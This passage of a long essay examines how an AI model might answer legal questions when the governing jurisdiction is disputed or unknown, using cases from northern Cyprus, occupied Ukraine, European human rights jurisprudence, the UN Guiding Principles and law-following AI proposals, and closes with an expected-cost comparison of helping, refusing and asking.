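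The International Court of Justice held in its 2024 opinion that Israel's obligations in Gaza were commensurate with its degree of effective control. This approach suits a moving front better than a single threshold, but nobody has drawn up a list of which duties apply at which degree. An assistant answering a resident near the front should give the date of its information and explain how to check who is in control, since control can change within a week and an outdated answer may be dangerous.

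### A divorce in northern Cyprus

Suppose a woman in Kyrenia, in northern Cyprus, tells an assistant that a local court granted her divorce last year. Her former husband has moved to London. She wants to know whether the divorce counts in the north, in the Republic of Cyprus and in England.

| Where | Does the divorce count? | What she should check |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Cyprus | Yes, once the court's decision is final | Whether the time for an appeal has passed |
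| Republic of Cyprus | Probably not by itself | What its registrars or a family lawyer there would require |
| England | Usually | Whether she or her husband lived in the north when the case began, and whether both had proper notice |

The answer in the middle row is the least certain. The Republic regards the TRNC's constitution and its 1983 proclamation as illegal, a position it restates in *The Cyprus Question*, and it told the Strasbourg court in *Cyprus v Turkey* that the northern courts had no lawful basis. A registrar in Limassol could therefore treat her as still married. Officials there might make practical exceptions for family records, so the assistant should present this answer as likely rather than settled.

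For England, the assistant can rely on *Emin v Yeldag* and the Family Law Act 1986. The Act generally requires that the divorce was effective where the court granted it and that at least one spouse had a sufficient link with that place, such as habitual residence. An English court can still refuse recognition, for example if the husband never received reasonable notice of the case.

All three answers describe what particular authorities do, so the assistant can give them without deciding who is sovereign in Kyrenia. It can tell her that the northern courts regard her as divorced, that the Republic does not accept those courts' authority, and that English courts have recognised such divorces since 2002. If she also asks about sovereignty, the assistant should tell her that no state except Turkey recognises the TRNC, rather than describe opinion as evenly divided.

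An answer based on only one government's law could seriously harm her. If the assistant used only northern law, she might remarry in Limassol and find that the Republic considered the new marriage void, or even bigamous. If it used only the Republic's law, it would tell her that she was still married, although every office she deals with in Kyrenia lists her as single. She might then pay for a second divorce that she doesn't need unless she has plans in the south. The assistant should ask where she intends to remarry and whether either of them owns property in the Republic, because a spouse whom the Republic still considers married may have a claim when the other dies.

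### When the enforced rule has to come first

The order of the three answers hardly matters for the divorce, but it does when a mistake could get the user arrested. Suppose a man in Melitopol, a Ukrainian city under Russian occupation since 2022, asks whether he may post a photo praising the Ukrainian army. (The US sanctions that cut off Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk don't name his province.) Ukrainian law allows the post, and under the Strasbourg judgments Russian law has no valid basis there. But the police in Melitopol enforce Russian law, which punishes "discrediting" Russia's armed forces with fines and, for repeat offenders, prison. The assistant should begin with that risk. It can then add that Ukraine and most other states consider the Russian rule unlawful, so that the warning doesn't read as an endorsement.

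The rules the occupier enforces may not be the only ones that can send a user in an occupied Ukrainian city to prison. In March 2022, Ukraine made several forms of collaboration with the occupier a crime. A teacher whom the occupation authorities have ordered to introduce the Russian curriculum needs to know that he could lose his job or his freedom now if he refuses, and that he could face a sentence of up to three years if he obeys and Ukraine retakes the city.

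The northern authorities in Cyprus will register the sale of a villa near Kyrenia and issue the buyer a deed. But if the land belonged to a Greek Cypriot before 1974, the Republic of Cyprus still regards that person or their heirs as the owner, and its courts have jailed people for marketing such land. A buyer who hears only about the northern deed may not learn of the other claim until they cross into the south.

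## Do human rights duties reach people outside a state's territory, and do they bind companies?

A state that has joined a human rights treaty owes duties to everyone on its territory, and sometimes to people abroad whom it controls or harms. The treaties don't directly bind companies, but under a UN standard companies should respect the same rights wherever they operate. When a user's national law is missing or in dispute, an AI model could treat any rights that hold everywhere as a minimum standard for its behaviour. For example, Ukrainian law, Russian law and treaties that both countries have joined all forbid the police in occupied Melitopol to torture a prisoner, so a model can tell a user there that such torture is illegal without deciding who governs the city.

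### Three kinds of control

Human rights treaties usually limit a state's duties to people within its "jurisdiction". Here the word means a link between a state and a person that makes the state answerable for that person's rights. It doesn't determine whose contract or criminal law applies. The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had jurisdiction over separatist-held Donetsk in this sense, but that Russian law had no valid basis there.

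Courts and UN bodies have based jurisdiction abroad on three kinds of control.

| What the state controls | Example | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Turkey in northern Cyprus | All the rights in the treaties it has joined |
| A person | British soldiers holding a prisoner in Iraq | The rights relevant to that person's situation |
| Someone's enjoyment of a right | Italian rescue services answering a distress call from a boat outside Italian waters | The right at stake, here the right to life |

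To decide whether a state owes human rights duties to people abroad, the European Court of Human Rights looks mainly at whether the state controls the territory or the person. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, also accepts control over a person's enjoyment of a right, so a state can owe duties to people its agents have never met.

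### From Belgrade to Basra

In April 1999 a NATO missile hit the Serbian state broadcaster's Belgrade building and killed 16 people. A survivor and relatives of the dead brought a case against the 17 NATO members that had joined the European Convention on Human Rights. They argued that a state's duties should match its control, so a state that could kill people from the air should at least have to respect their right to life. In *Banković* (2001) the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected the case. It held that jurisdiction is mainly territorial, and that states could not divide up the Convention's rights and tailor them to the circumstances. The Court later explained that harming people abroad through a single, instantaneous act did not by itself bring them within a state's jurisdiction.

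*Al-Skeini* (2011) concerned six Iraqis who died in and around Basra in 2003, while Britain was an occupying power there. One of them, Baha Mousa, died after British soldiers beat him in custody. Most of the others were shot dead during patrols and raids. Britain accepted that it had jurisdiction over Mousa, because it had detained him, but not over the rest. The Court found that Britain had jurisdiction over all six, because it had taken responsibility for security in south-east Iraq and its soldiers were carrying out security operations when the people died.

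The Court also dropped its view that rights can't be divided up. A state that controls a person but not the territory now owes that person only the rights relevant to their situation, so soldiers on patrol must respect the right to life but needn't organise free elections. In 2014 the Court applied similar reasoning to a death at a checkpoint under Dutch command, although the Netherlands was not an occupying power in Iraq.

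### War in Georgia and Ukraine

In *Georgia v Russia (II)* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights treated the five-day war of August 2008 separately from its aftermath. After the ceasefire on 12 August, Russia had effective control of South Ossetia, Abkhazia and an adjacent buffer zone. According to Just Security's *Georgia v. Russia*, the Court found Russia responsible for violations including unlawful killing, torture, arbitrary detention and looting. For the five days of fighting, the judges found by 11 votes to 6 that Russia had no jurisdiction. They reasoned that armies fighting over an area "in a context of chaos" control neither the area nor the people in it. Russia still had a duty to investigate deaths during the fighting.

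Eight months later, the Court held that Russia did have jurisdiction over Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian agent whom two men poisoned in London in 2006. The two rulings are hard to reconcile because they imply that a state has more control over a man it poisons abroad than over a town it bombs there.

In the case that Ukraine and the Netherlands brought against Russia, France and the United Kingdom intervened to argue that the Convention should apply only where a state controls territory or has someone in custody. According to *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (Khachatryan, 2025), the British government warned that a broader rule would expose battlefield decisions to unlimited scrutiny. Belgium, Spain and others replied that planned cross-border fire is itself a form of control over people.

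In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights sided largely with the second group. It found that Russia had planned its attacks between 2014 and 2022 to take Ukrainian territory, and that such planning was "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos". Russia had therefore assumed "a degree of responsibility" for the people its attacks affected, even in places it never controlled. This jurisdiction lasted until 16 September 2022, when Russia stopped being a party to the Convention. In explaining why it was rethinking its approach, the Court described the 2022 invasion as a watershed in the Convention's history.

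Khachatryan was too optimistic in welcoming the judgment for closing the loophole that the Georgian case had seemed to create. Three months later, seven judges of the same court, the European Court of Human Rights, decided *Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025). The case concerned Stan Storimans, a Dutch journalist who died on 12 August 2008, the last day of the Georgian war, when a missile carrying cluster munitions hit the town of Gori. A Dutch investigation identified the missile as an Iskander, a type that only Russia possessed. The Dutch government argued that there was no chaos in Gori, which Georgian troops had reportedly already left, or at the launch site, which must have been in Russia.

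The judges unanimously followed the 2021 ruling and found no jurisdiction over the strike itself. They considered the Ukraine ruling specific to the evidence about that war. But they found that Russia had failed to investigate, and awarded €10,000 each to two injured colleagues and €10,000 jointly to Storimans's family. For now, a person injured by a foreign missile may have rights under the Convention if the attack was part of a long campaign to seize territory, but not if it came during a short war. That distinction is hard to defend to the victims, and a lawyer could not confidently predict how the Court would treat the next conflict.

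### Messages intercepted in Britain

A chatbot user's words may pass through several countries. The closest European case is *Wieder and Guarnieri v United Kingdom* (2023). After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of British bulk surveillance in 2013, Joshua Wieder, an American IT specialist living in Florida, and Claudio Guarnieri, an Italian security researcher living in Berlin, suspected that British intelligence had intercepted their communications. They complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British body that hears such claims. It refused to examine their human rights complaints because the two men were outside the United Kingdom.

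The European Court held that an interference with someone's privacy happens where the state intercepts, searches, examines and uses their messages, which in this case was Britain. It rejected the British government's argument that the interference happens where the person is. The Court compared interception to a police search of a home whose owner is abroad, and said nobody would seriously suggest that such a search fell outside the state's jurisdiction. It found a violation of the right to privacy because it had already ruled in 2021 that the British surveillance rules lacked adequate safeguards.

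The Court treated the case as one about British conduct in Britain, so it did not need to extend jurisdiction beyond Britain's borders, and the men's nationality and residence made no difference. Suppose a woman in Nairobi uses a chatbot whose provider stores her conversations in London. If British intelligence searches them there, Britain must respect her right to privacy under the Convention, even though Kenya is not a European state and she has never left it.

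*Wieder* would not settle most of the other questions in this field for her. It binds Britain, not the chatbot company, and although it protects her privacy, it doesn't determine whether she may record a phone call in Nairobi. The Court also didn't decide what happens when a state gets the same data by hacking a device abroad.

A later case came closer to that situation. In 2020 French police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network with a server in France, and copied data from phones in many countries. In *A.L. and E.J. v. France* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that France had jurisdiction over the remote retrieval of users' data and its transfer to Britain. The two men who brought the case still lost, because they had not first used the remedies available in French courts. The woman in Nairobi might likewise have to bring a claim in London first, which would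 be expensive and difficult without knowing whether anyone had read her messages.

Germany's Constitutional Court reached a similar result on different grounds in 2020. It held that the German constitution's basic rights bind the state wherever it acts, so they protect foreigners abroad when German intelligence monitors their communications.

### The UN Human Rights Committee and the American objection

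The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which more than 170 states have joined, is worded more narrowly than the European Convention. Article 2 requires each state to respect and ensure the rights of everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The UN Human Rights Committee interpreted those words in the case of Sergio López Burgos, a Uruguayan trade unionist who had fled to Argentina. In 1976 Uruguayan agents kidnapped him in Buenos Aires, held him for about two weeks and secretly took him to Uruguay. The Committee concluded in 1981 that Uruguay had violated the Covenant from the moment of the kidnapping. The Committee said it would be "unconscionable" to let a state do on another state's territory what it may not do on its own.

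The Committee has since stated its position in general comments, its published interpretations of the Covenant. General Comment 31 (2004) extends the Covenant to anyone within a state's "power or effective control", even outside its territory, and expressly includes stateless people. General Comment 36 (2018), on the right to life, goes further and covers anyone whose enjoyment of that right is under a state's power or effective control, including people whose lives the state's activities affect in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". Storimans would probably have been within Russia's jurisdiction under that test.

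Two cases about migrants at sea show that the choice of test can affect the outcome. In October 2013 a boat sank in Malta's search and rescue zone in the Mediterranean, and more than 200 people drowned. Passengers had called Italian rescuers repeatedly, and an Italian navy ship was nearby. The Committee found in 2021 that these facts created a "special relationship of dependency" and brought the passengers within Italy's jurisdiction. In *S.S. and Others v. Italy*, survivors of a 2017 sinking accused Italy of directing a Libyan operation to take migrants back. The European Court rejected the case in June 2025, finding that Italy did not have jurisdiction. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *The End of 'Contactless Control' or the Time to Overcome Jurisdictional Constraints?* (2025), many academics had expected the Court to accept that a state can have control without physical contact.

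The United States rejects the Committee's approach altogether. It reads "and" in article 2 literally, so in its view the Covenant protects a person only if they are both on a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The drafting history gives this reading some support. In 1950 Eleanor Roosevelt, who represented the United States in the negotiations, explained that the words about territory would avoid a duty to legislate for people in the countries the Allies then occupied.

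American officials have disagreed about this. In a 2010 memo that later became public, Harold Koh, the State Department's chief lawyer, argued that the strict reading was not the best one. He wrote that the duty to "respect" rights should apply abroad where a state has control over someone, while the duty to "ensure" them makes sense mainly at home because it requires laws and institutions. The government nevertheless repeated its traditional position before the Committee in 2014.

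Koh's distinction seems right to the extent that a state doesn't need to control a foreign country's courts to refrain from kidnapping someone. The International Court of Justice also held in 2004 that the Covenant can apply outside a state's territory. However, the Committee's general comments are not binding, and the United States, where several of the largest AI companies are based, does not accept them on this point. If the woman in Nairobi used a chatbot with servers in Virginia, the US government would say that the Covenant gave her no right to privacy against American intelligence.

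### What the UN asks of companies

Human rights treaties impose duties on states, including a duty to protect people from abuse by companies. The treaties affect companies mostly through national statutes on matters such as discrimination, data protection and labour. Courts occasionally go further. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada let Eritrean workers proceed with a claim that a Canadian mining company was complicit in forced labour, because customary international law might apply to companies directly. The parties settled, so no court decided whether that law applied to the company.

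The main international standard for companies is the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, by the scholar John Ruggie. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in June 2011, according to *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2011), a UN guide to interpreting them. They are not a treaty and courts cannot enforce them directly, but courts can use them to interpret binding law. A Dutch court did so in 2021 when it ordered Shell to cut its emissions, although an appeal court set that order aside in 2024.

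The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply the responsibility to respect human rights to every company, wherever it operates and whether or not the local government meets its own duties. These rights include at least those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the two main UN covenants, along with basic labour rights. Under the principles, a company should avoid infringing these rights, look for harm that its products may cause, consult the people affected, and help to put right any harm it has caused. If it can't address all harm at once, it should start with the most severe harm and any that delay would make impossible to repair.

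Under Principle 23, companies should comply with "all applicable laws" and respect human rights. When the law conflicts with those rights, companies should "seek ways to honour the principles" of human rights as far as the circumstances allow, and be able to show what they did. They should treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a legal compliance issue everywhere.

Principle 23 rules out treating local law as a complete excuse, but it does not tell companies to break the law. It also leaves open which laws are "applicable", so it would not help a company with users in Crimea choose between Russian and Ukrainian statutes.

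In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo account to send a foreign website a summary of government instructions on how to cover the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information that helped to identify him, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Yahoo's excuse was that its staff in China had to obey Chinese law.

A company facing such a demand today has other options. BIICL, a legal research institute in London, lists complying in a different way, challenging the law in court, delaying compliance, "responsible non-compliance" and leaving the country. An AI company asked for a dissident's conversations could insist on a formal court order and hand over only what the order covered. It could also decide in advance not to store conversations in that country. Refusing outright is much riskier if the company has local employees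 the police can arrest.

### AI companies' own commitments

Three older technology companies have committed to the Guiding Principles by name, Microsoft and Google in their human rights statements and Meta in a 2021 policy. All three also joined the Global Network Initiative, whose member companies promise to interpret government demands for censorship or user data narrowly and to let independent assessors examine how they handle those demands.

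Companies can change such commitments. Google's 2018 AI principles listed technologies it would not pursue, including any whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google dropped the list in February 2025. It now promises human oversight, due diligence and feedback to keep its work in line with the same principles of international law and human rights. A promise to follow a process is more flexible than a prohibition, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when Google has broken it.

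OpenAI and Anthropic have written human rights into the rules for their models. OpenAI does this mainly through its red-line principles, which exclude help with persecution or mass surveillance. Anthropic based some of its 2023 principles for Claude on the Universal Declaration, one of which was to choose the response most supportive of "life, liberty, and personal security". Anthropic's 2026 constitution includes privacy and political and religious freedom among the values Claude should weigh.

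The Guiding Principles cover matters that rules for a model's behaviour do not, including suppliers, investors' money, the workers who label training data, and remedies for people whom a product has harmed. They don't specify how a chatbot should respond to a particular request. A company with a good human rights policy could therefore still have a model that helps a secret police force sort its files. A company could also have a careful model but give injured users no way to complain.

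### How much would a human rights floor settle?

Suppose four users write to a chatbot without mentioning a country. The table applies the Covenant to their requests.

| Request | What the Covenant provides | Does it settle the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| "Help me list the members of a banned religion for the police" | Freedom of religion and a ban on discrimination | Yes, the model should refuse |
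| "How long can the police hold my brother before he sees a judge?" | A person arrested on a criminal charge must see a judge "promptly" | Only partly |
| "May I record my landlord without telling him?" | A right to privacy for the landlord, and rights to a fair hearing and free expression for the tenant | No |
| "May I grow cannabis on my balcony?" | Nothing specific | No |

The floor works best for the first request, because the answer is the same everywhere and the model doesn't have to know whether a local statute bans the religion. Kolt and colleagues similarly think a well-aligned system would clearly not follow laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They mention universal human rights as one possible standard for an AI system where domestic law violates those rights.

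Human rights have advantages over a company's own list of values for this purpose. Every UN member has joined at least one of the main UN human rights treaties, so each member's government has agreed to some of the rules a model would apply. The rights mostly don't depend on nationality, which helps stateless users. They can also apply on both sides of a territorial dispute. Russia and Ukraine, for example, are both parties to the Covenant. Taiwan cannot join UN treaties, but it wrote the Covenant into its own law in 2009, and Kosovo's constitution gives direct effect to the Covenant and the European Convention.

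The question about the user's brother shows the limits of such general rules. The UN Human Rights Committee considers 48 hours ordinarily enough to bring a suspect before a judge, with longer delays only in exceptional cases. A model can tell the family this, and it may reassure them that the police can't hold him indefinitely. But the national deadline may be 24 hours or several days, and that is the one his lawyer will need. A user who mistook the 48 hours for local law might complain too late, or accuse the police of breaking a deadline that doesn't exist.

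In the landlord's case, the rights conflict, and California and New York balance them differently. Neither choice obviously violates the Covenant, because human rights law leaves states considerable room to balance rights. A model that tried to derive a worldwide rule from the Covenant would be inventing a law that no legislature had passed.

States also disagree about what the rights cover. In 1994 the UN Human Rights Committee found that a Tasmanian law against sex between men violated the right to privacy, yet more than 60 countries still have such laws. The Covenant requires states to prohibit advocacy of racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence, but the United States accepted the treaty on condition that the requirement would not restrict free speech. If a model's minimum standard included only the points on which every government agrees, it would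 protect very little. A stricter standard would conflict with the law that some of the model's users live under.

That disagreement may be justified, but the model must not hide the local law. Suppose a gay man in Uganda, where sex between men can lead to life imprisonment, asks whether it is safe to join a dating app. Under the Committee's view, a model should not refuse to discuss his relationships just because local law condemns them. But, as with the man in Melitopol who wanted to praise the Ukrainian army, it should first explain the law that the police enforce and warn him that police or blackmailers may use such apps to find people.

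The floor is therefore much more useful for deciding what the model should refuse to do than for telling users which rules apply to them.

### A private company as interpreter

If a chatbot applied a minimum human rights standard, the company that trains the model would have to interpret it. Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems that choose which laws to follow could make the law more uncertain, apply it unequally and eventually erode the rule of law. They think the hardest cases are laws that are unfair but not plainly abhorrent, such as a tax that mainly harms a minority with little political power. A court that struck down such a tax would have to publish its reasons, and the government could appeal. If a model instead declined to help people calculate what they owe, they might never learn why.

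A similar argument arose about social media. In 2018 David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, proposed that platforms base their content rules on human rights law instead of their own preferences. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek responded that this law is often too indeterminate to constrain companies, which could use the language of human rights to justify decisions they wanted to make anyway.

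Meta's Oversight Board offers some evidence that human rights law can constrain a company when someone outside its management interprets it. Meta set up the board to review its decisions on posts, and since 2021 the board has overruled the company many times using the free expression rules in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. But the board chooses its cases and publishes decisions on only a tiny fraction of disputes. It also reviews individual posts, which stay the same while it deliberates, whereas a chatbot may give a different answer to the next person who asks.

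A company that rejects a human rights floor still needs some other standard for deciding whether its chatbot should help list the members of a banned religion. Using human rights at least lets outsiders argue from a public text and decades of published rulings, provided the company publishes which rights it applies and how it interprets them. Under the Guiding Principles, the company should also provide a complaints channel that affected people can use directly. That channel should be open to people who never used the chatbot, since those on the list would have the strongest grounds for complaint.

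## What should a model do when it cannot tell which law applies?

A model doesn't need to know which law applies if every law that might apply leads to the same answer. If the answers differ, it should usually give the rule for each likely place or ask which place the user means. When one place is very likely and a mistake would do little harm, it can state its assumption and go ahead. An AI agent that signs, pays or files something needs more certainty, because the user may have no chance to catch a mistake.

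### Eight possible defaults

| Default | Where it works best | Its worst failure |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's home law | The provider's own duties, such as whether it may keep a transcript | A tenant abroad gets confident advice from the wrong country |
| Most likely law | Minor questions on a service whose users nearly all live under one law | The same minority gets the wrong answer every time |
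| Strictest plausible law | Deadlines and other matters where caution costs little | One country's censorship reaches everyone |
| Most permissive plausible law | General knowledge that nobody will act on | A user commits a crime after reading that the act was legal |
| Harm-based rule that ignores legality | Requests that are dangerous everywhere, such as building a bomb | A user goes to prison for something harmless |
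| Human rights floor | Requests to help with persecution | A user still doesn't know the local deadline or procedure |
| Asking the user | One missing fact decides the answer, and the user knows it | Someone in danger has to wait, or reveals where they are |
| Conditional answer | Two or three possible laws that differ on one clear point | The answer is too long, or the user follows the wrong part of it |

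The provider's home law is the hardest default to justify, although it is the easiest for a company to apply. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California. If their models applied California's recording law to all users, a tenant in New York who asked about a lawful recording would get the answer that it was a crime.

A model that assumes the most likely law will make fewer mistakes than one that assumes any other single law, but its mistakes will all affect the same people. If four fifths of a service's users live in one country and the model assumes that country's law, it will be wrong for the other fifth whenever their law differs. Recent immigrants are more likely to be in that minority and less likely to notice the error.

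Following the strictest plausible law works well for deadlines. If a user might have two years to sue under one country's law and three under another's, advice to sue within two is safe under both. This approach doesn't work when two laws make opposite demands. For example, a teacher in an occupied Ukrainian city could be punished by one government for teaching the Russian curriculum and by the other for refusing to.

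Applying the most permissive law respects the user's freedom, but the user bears the risk if a stricter law turns out to apply. Judging only by harm has a similar weakness. A photo praising the Ukrainian army harms nobody, so a model following that rule would not warn the man in Melitopol of the legal risk before he posted it.

A model can combine these defaults because they don't all serve the same purpose. Harm-based rules and human rights help it decide whether to assist at all, while asking the user questions and giving conditional answers help it work out which law to explain. For example, a model could refuse to help persecute a religious minority in any country and still ask a tenant which city the flat is in.

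If a system has to answer before it knows the location, Wang and Suresh suggest a brief answer covering several jurisdictions. A model that assumes one country should name it at the start of the answer, so the user sees it before relying on the rest.

### How courts fill a similar gap

Courts face a related problem when foreign law governs a case but nobody has proved what that law is. The leading English decision is the UK Supreme Court's *FS Cairo (Nile Plaza) LLC v Brownlie* (2021). In 2010, a car crash in Egypt killed Lady Brownlie's husband and seriously injured her during a guided tour she had booked through their Cairo hotel. She sued the company behind the hotel in England. Both sides accepted that Egyptian law governed her claims, but the company argued that her evidence of Egyptian law didn't cover all of them.

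Lord Leggatt, who wrote the unanimous judgment, distinguished two rules that earlier cases had often confused. Under the default rule, an English court applies English law in its own right if neither side argues that foreign law governs the case. In a well-known 1976 case, the contract was in Dutch and expressly chose Dutch law, but neither side relied on it, so the court applied English law. The decision became the leading English authority on sellers who keep ownership of goods until the buyer pays. Each side is free to raise foreign law, so if neither does, they have in effect agreed to do without it.

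Lady Brownlie couldn't use the default rule because she had based her claims on Egyptian law. She could instead use the presumption of similarity, which lets a court infer what foreign law probably contains. It applies only where the foreign law can reasonably be expected to lead to the same result as English law. The UK Supreme Court held that this was enough to let her claims go ahead, but warned that relying on the presumption alone at trial could be much riskier.

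The judgment gives examples of what courts will and won't presume about foreign law. In 1909 an English judge refused to presume that Monte Carlo had England's gambling laws, because everyone knew roulette was legal there. In 2001 an Australian court refused to presume that Germany taxed capital gains as Australia did. But a court can expect to find some principles, such as a duty to pay for goods one has promised to buy, in any developed legal system. Lord Leggatt thought it might be reasonable to presume that foreign law lets a widow claim damages for bereavement, but harder to presume the same for an unmarried partner.

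Critics such as the legal scholar Richard Fentiman regard the presumption as a fiction and find it inconsistent to rely on foreign law and then offer English law as evidence of it. Lord Leggatt replied that this criticism would have force if courts applied the presumption rigidly, but that they have never had to make unrealistic assumptions about foreign law.

### How far can a chatbot copy the courts?

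A chatbot can use the presumption of similarity for broad principles. If a user has been hit by a careless driver and doesn't name a country, it can say that the driver probably owes compensation. It should not presume anything about the time limit or the maximum award, which vary too much. It also should not use the presumption for rules on recording calls, because these are already known to differ between jurisdictions.

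The default rule is much less suitable for a chatbot. A court has at least two parties, usually with lawyers, and either can point out that foreign law applies. A chatbot has one user, who may not know that the law differs between places. A tenant who doesn't mention a country hasn't agreed to use American law. The landlord also has an interest in the answer but isn't in the conversation to object.

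A model has no home law to fall back on, as an English court does, unless the provider's counts. The missing information is usually different too. In Brownlie's case, everyone knew which country's law applied but lacked evidence of its content. A chatbot may have information about the recording laws of both New York and California but not about which state the user is in. Presuming that the two states' laws are similar would make its answer worse.

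A court can also dismiss a claim without deciding what a foreign rule is, if the claimant had to prove the rule and failed. A chatbot can't put the burden of proof on the user in this way, because the user came to it to find out what the rule is.

One part of the judgment does suit a chatbot with web search. Lord Leggatt pointed out that, with so much law now online, a copy of the foreign statute may be enough to show what the law is without an expert witness, and is a much more secure basis than a presumption. Once the user is known to be in Egypt, the model should look up the Egyptian rule instead of inferring it from another country's.

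### Which laws should an AI agent obey?

Researchers who want AI systems to follow the law have paid more attention to why the systems should do so than to which country's law they should follow. Kolt and colleagues, a partial exception, think an AI system will have to determine the jurisdiction for each decision or action and then apply that jurisdiction's rules. This is better than assigning each user one country, because a tenant who records a call in New York about a flat in Berlin needs New York law for the recording and German law for the tenancy.

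Under one proposal, a system could determine the jurisdiction from real-time location data, information about the user or the business deploying it, and agreements that specify which law applies. It could then consult an up-to-date legal database for that jurisdiction, and its system prompt could contain rules for choosing between jurisdictions. The proposal also includes tests of how accurately systems make this choice.

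An agreement on the applicable law is useful in a dispute between the people who signed it, but it can't make a secret recording legal in California. Kolt and colleagues don't rank their sources of evidence or say what a system should do if they conflict. However, their discussion of agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, suggests that the system could ask. A human agent sometimes has a duty to ask the person they act for to clarify an instruction, and an AI agent that can't tell where a contract will take effect could do the same.

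O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break the law for their principals. They don't think an agent should have to obey every law, because that might be too burdensome. It matters much more that an agent doesn't commit murder, or violate the constitution when acting for a government, than that it doesn't jaywalk. They would also let agents take some actions that might turn out to be unlawful, since it can be hard to predict how a law applies, and legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

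Ranking laws by importance reduces the problem of unknown jurisdiction. Nearly every country forbids murder, theft and fraud, so an agent can avoid them without knowing where it is. Location matters more for local rules, which are often less important. But some acts that are legal in one country, such as criticising the king or smoking cannabis, can lead to prison in another.

When the law is unclear, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent could predict how a court would rule. American federal courts already do this when they have to apply state law on a point the state's courts haven't settled. The agent should leave improper influences, such as a judge's willingness to take bribes, out of its prediction. This method works only once the agent knows which court to predict. An agent asked who owns a house in northern Cyprus could accurately predict that a court in the north would uphold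 the buyer's title and that a court in the south would reject it, but it still wouldn't know which ruling to follow.

The case for using law instead of moral principles is also weaker in contested territory. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises four advantages of law: democratic legitimacy, a small set of authoritative texts, relatively precise rules, and established ways to settle disagreements. An occupier's decrees may be precise, but they have no democratic legitimacy, and each side's courts settle disagreements only for people who accept those courts.

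O'Keefe and colleagues list ten questions in their research agenda, none of them about which country's law an agent should follow. In one, they raise the related danger that a single judge could change how every law-following agent in the country behaves, and they suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges should hear such cases instead. A model that applied its provider's home law to everyone would extend this problem across borders, since a ruling in San Francisco could change the advice tenants receive in Nairobi.

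O'Keefe (2025) concedes in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that, because AI systems can't yet hold legal duties, telling one to follow the law is a bit like telling a cow to. Kolt and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the AI with a human in the same position, but the law that applies to that human would depend on where they are. If an agent running in Virginia records a call for a tenant in Toronto, the imagined human could be in either place.

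### When is asking worth the trouble?

A simple calculation shows how confidence and the harm from mistakes affect the choice. Suppose a tenant wants help secretly recording a landlord, and the model thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the tenant is in place A, where this is lawful, and a 20 per cent chance of place B, where it is a crime. On an illustrative scale of harm, wrongly helping scores 10, wrongly refusing scores 3, and asking scores 1 because it takes the user's time.

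| Response | Cost if the user is in A | Cost if the user is in B | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 0 | 10 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Refuse | 3 | 0 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |
| Ask where the user is, then help or refuse | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If everyone tells the truth, asking is the best of the three options, with half the expected loss of helping. If one in ten users in B claims to be in A, the model wrongly helps 2 per cent of all users, which adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and raises the expected loss of asking to 1.2. At this level of confidence, asking is better than helping everyone without a question unless at least half of the users in B give a false answer.

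As the model becomes more confident that the user is in A, the question becomes less useful. Let *p* be the probability of A. Helping without asking has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − *p*), and asking costs 1. The two are equal when 1 − *p* is 0.1, so asking stops being worthwhile once the model is more than 90 per cent confident that the recording is lawful. In general, the threshold is:

confidence needed to help without asking = 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of wrongly helping)

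If the harm from wrongly helping were only 3, the threshold would fall to about 67 per cent, and the model could answer this tenant without asking a question first. For a minor matter such as a parking rule, the model can therefore often just answer and state which law it is assuming.

The model should refuse without asking when *p* is below a third, because the expected loss from refusing, 3 × *p*, is then less than the loss of 1 from asking. With these values, the model should ask when its confidence is between 33 and 90 per cent. If one in ten users in B gives a false answer, that range shrinks to between 50 and 89 per cent.

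If asking the user has an expected loss above about 2.3, because the user is in a hurry or could get into trouble by answering, then helping or refusing is better than asking at every value of *p*. This is because helping and refusing both have an expected loss of about 2.3 when *p* is about 77 per cent, and at any other value one of them has a lower loss.

A conditional answer explains both rules, so the model doesn't have to ask which one applies. Suppose the longer answer imposes a loss of 0.5 on every reader. If a quarter of users in B make the recording despite the warning, the expected loss is 0.5 + (0.2 × 0.25 × 10) = 1, the same as the loss from asking when all users tell the truth. If fewer than a quarter do, the conditional answer is better. It also helps someone who is asking on behalf of a brother in another state.

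These figures can't determine how a real chatbot should behave, because nobody has measured how bad each outcome would be, and people will disagree about it. For example, much of the harm from an unlawful recording falls on the landlord, and a company that counted only its users' satisfaction would leave that out. The probability can also be misleading, because a model may be very confident that the user is in the United States but unsure which state they are in, and recording rules vary by state.

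### Why not always apply the strictest law?

If models obeyed the strictest law that could apply, any government could restrict what people read in every other country by passing a statute. In Thailand, for example, people can be imprisoned for up to 15 years for insulting the king. A model that followed Thai law whenever it couldn't rule out that the user was in Thailand would refuse to help a student in Manchester write a critical essay about the Thai monarchy. Some companies might still prefer this policy, because no government could then accuse them of breaking its rules.

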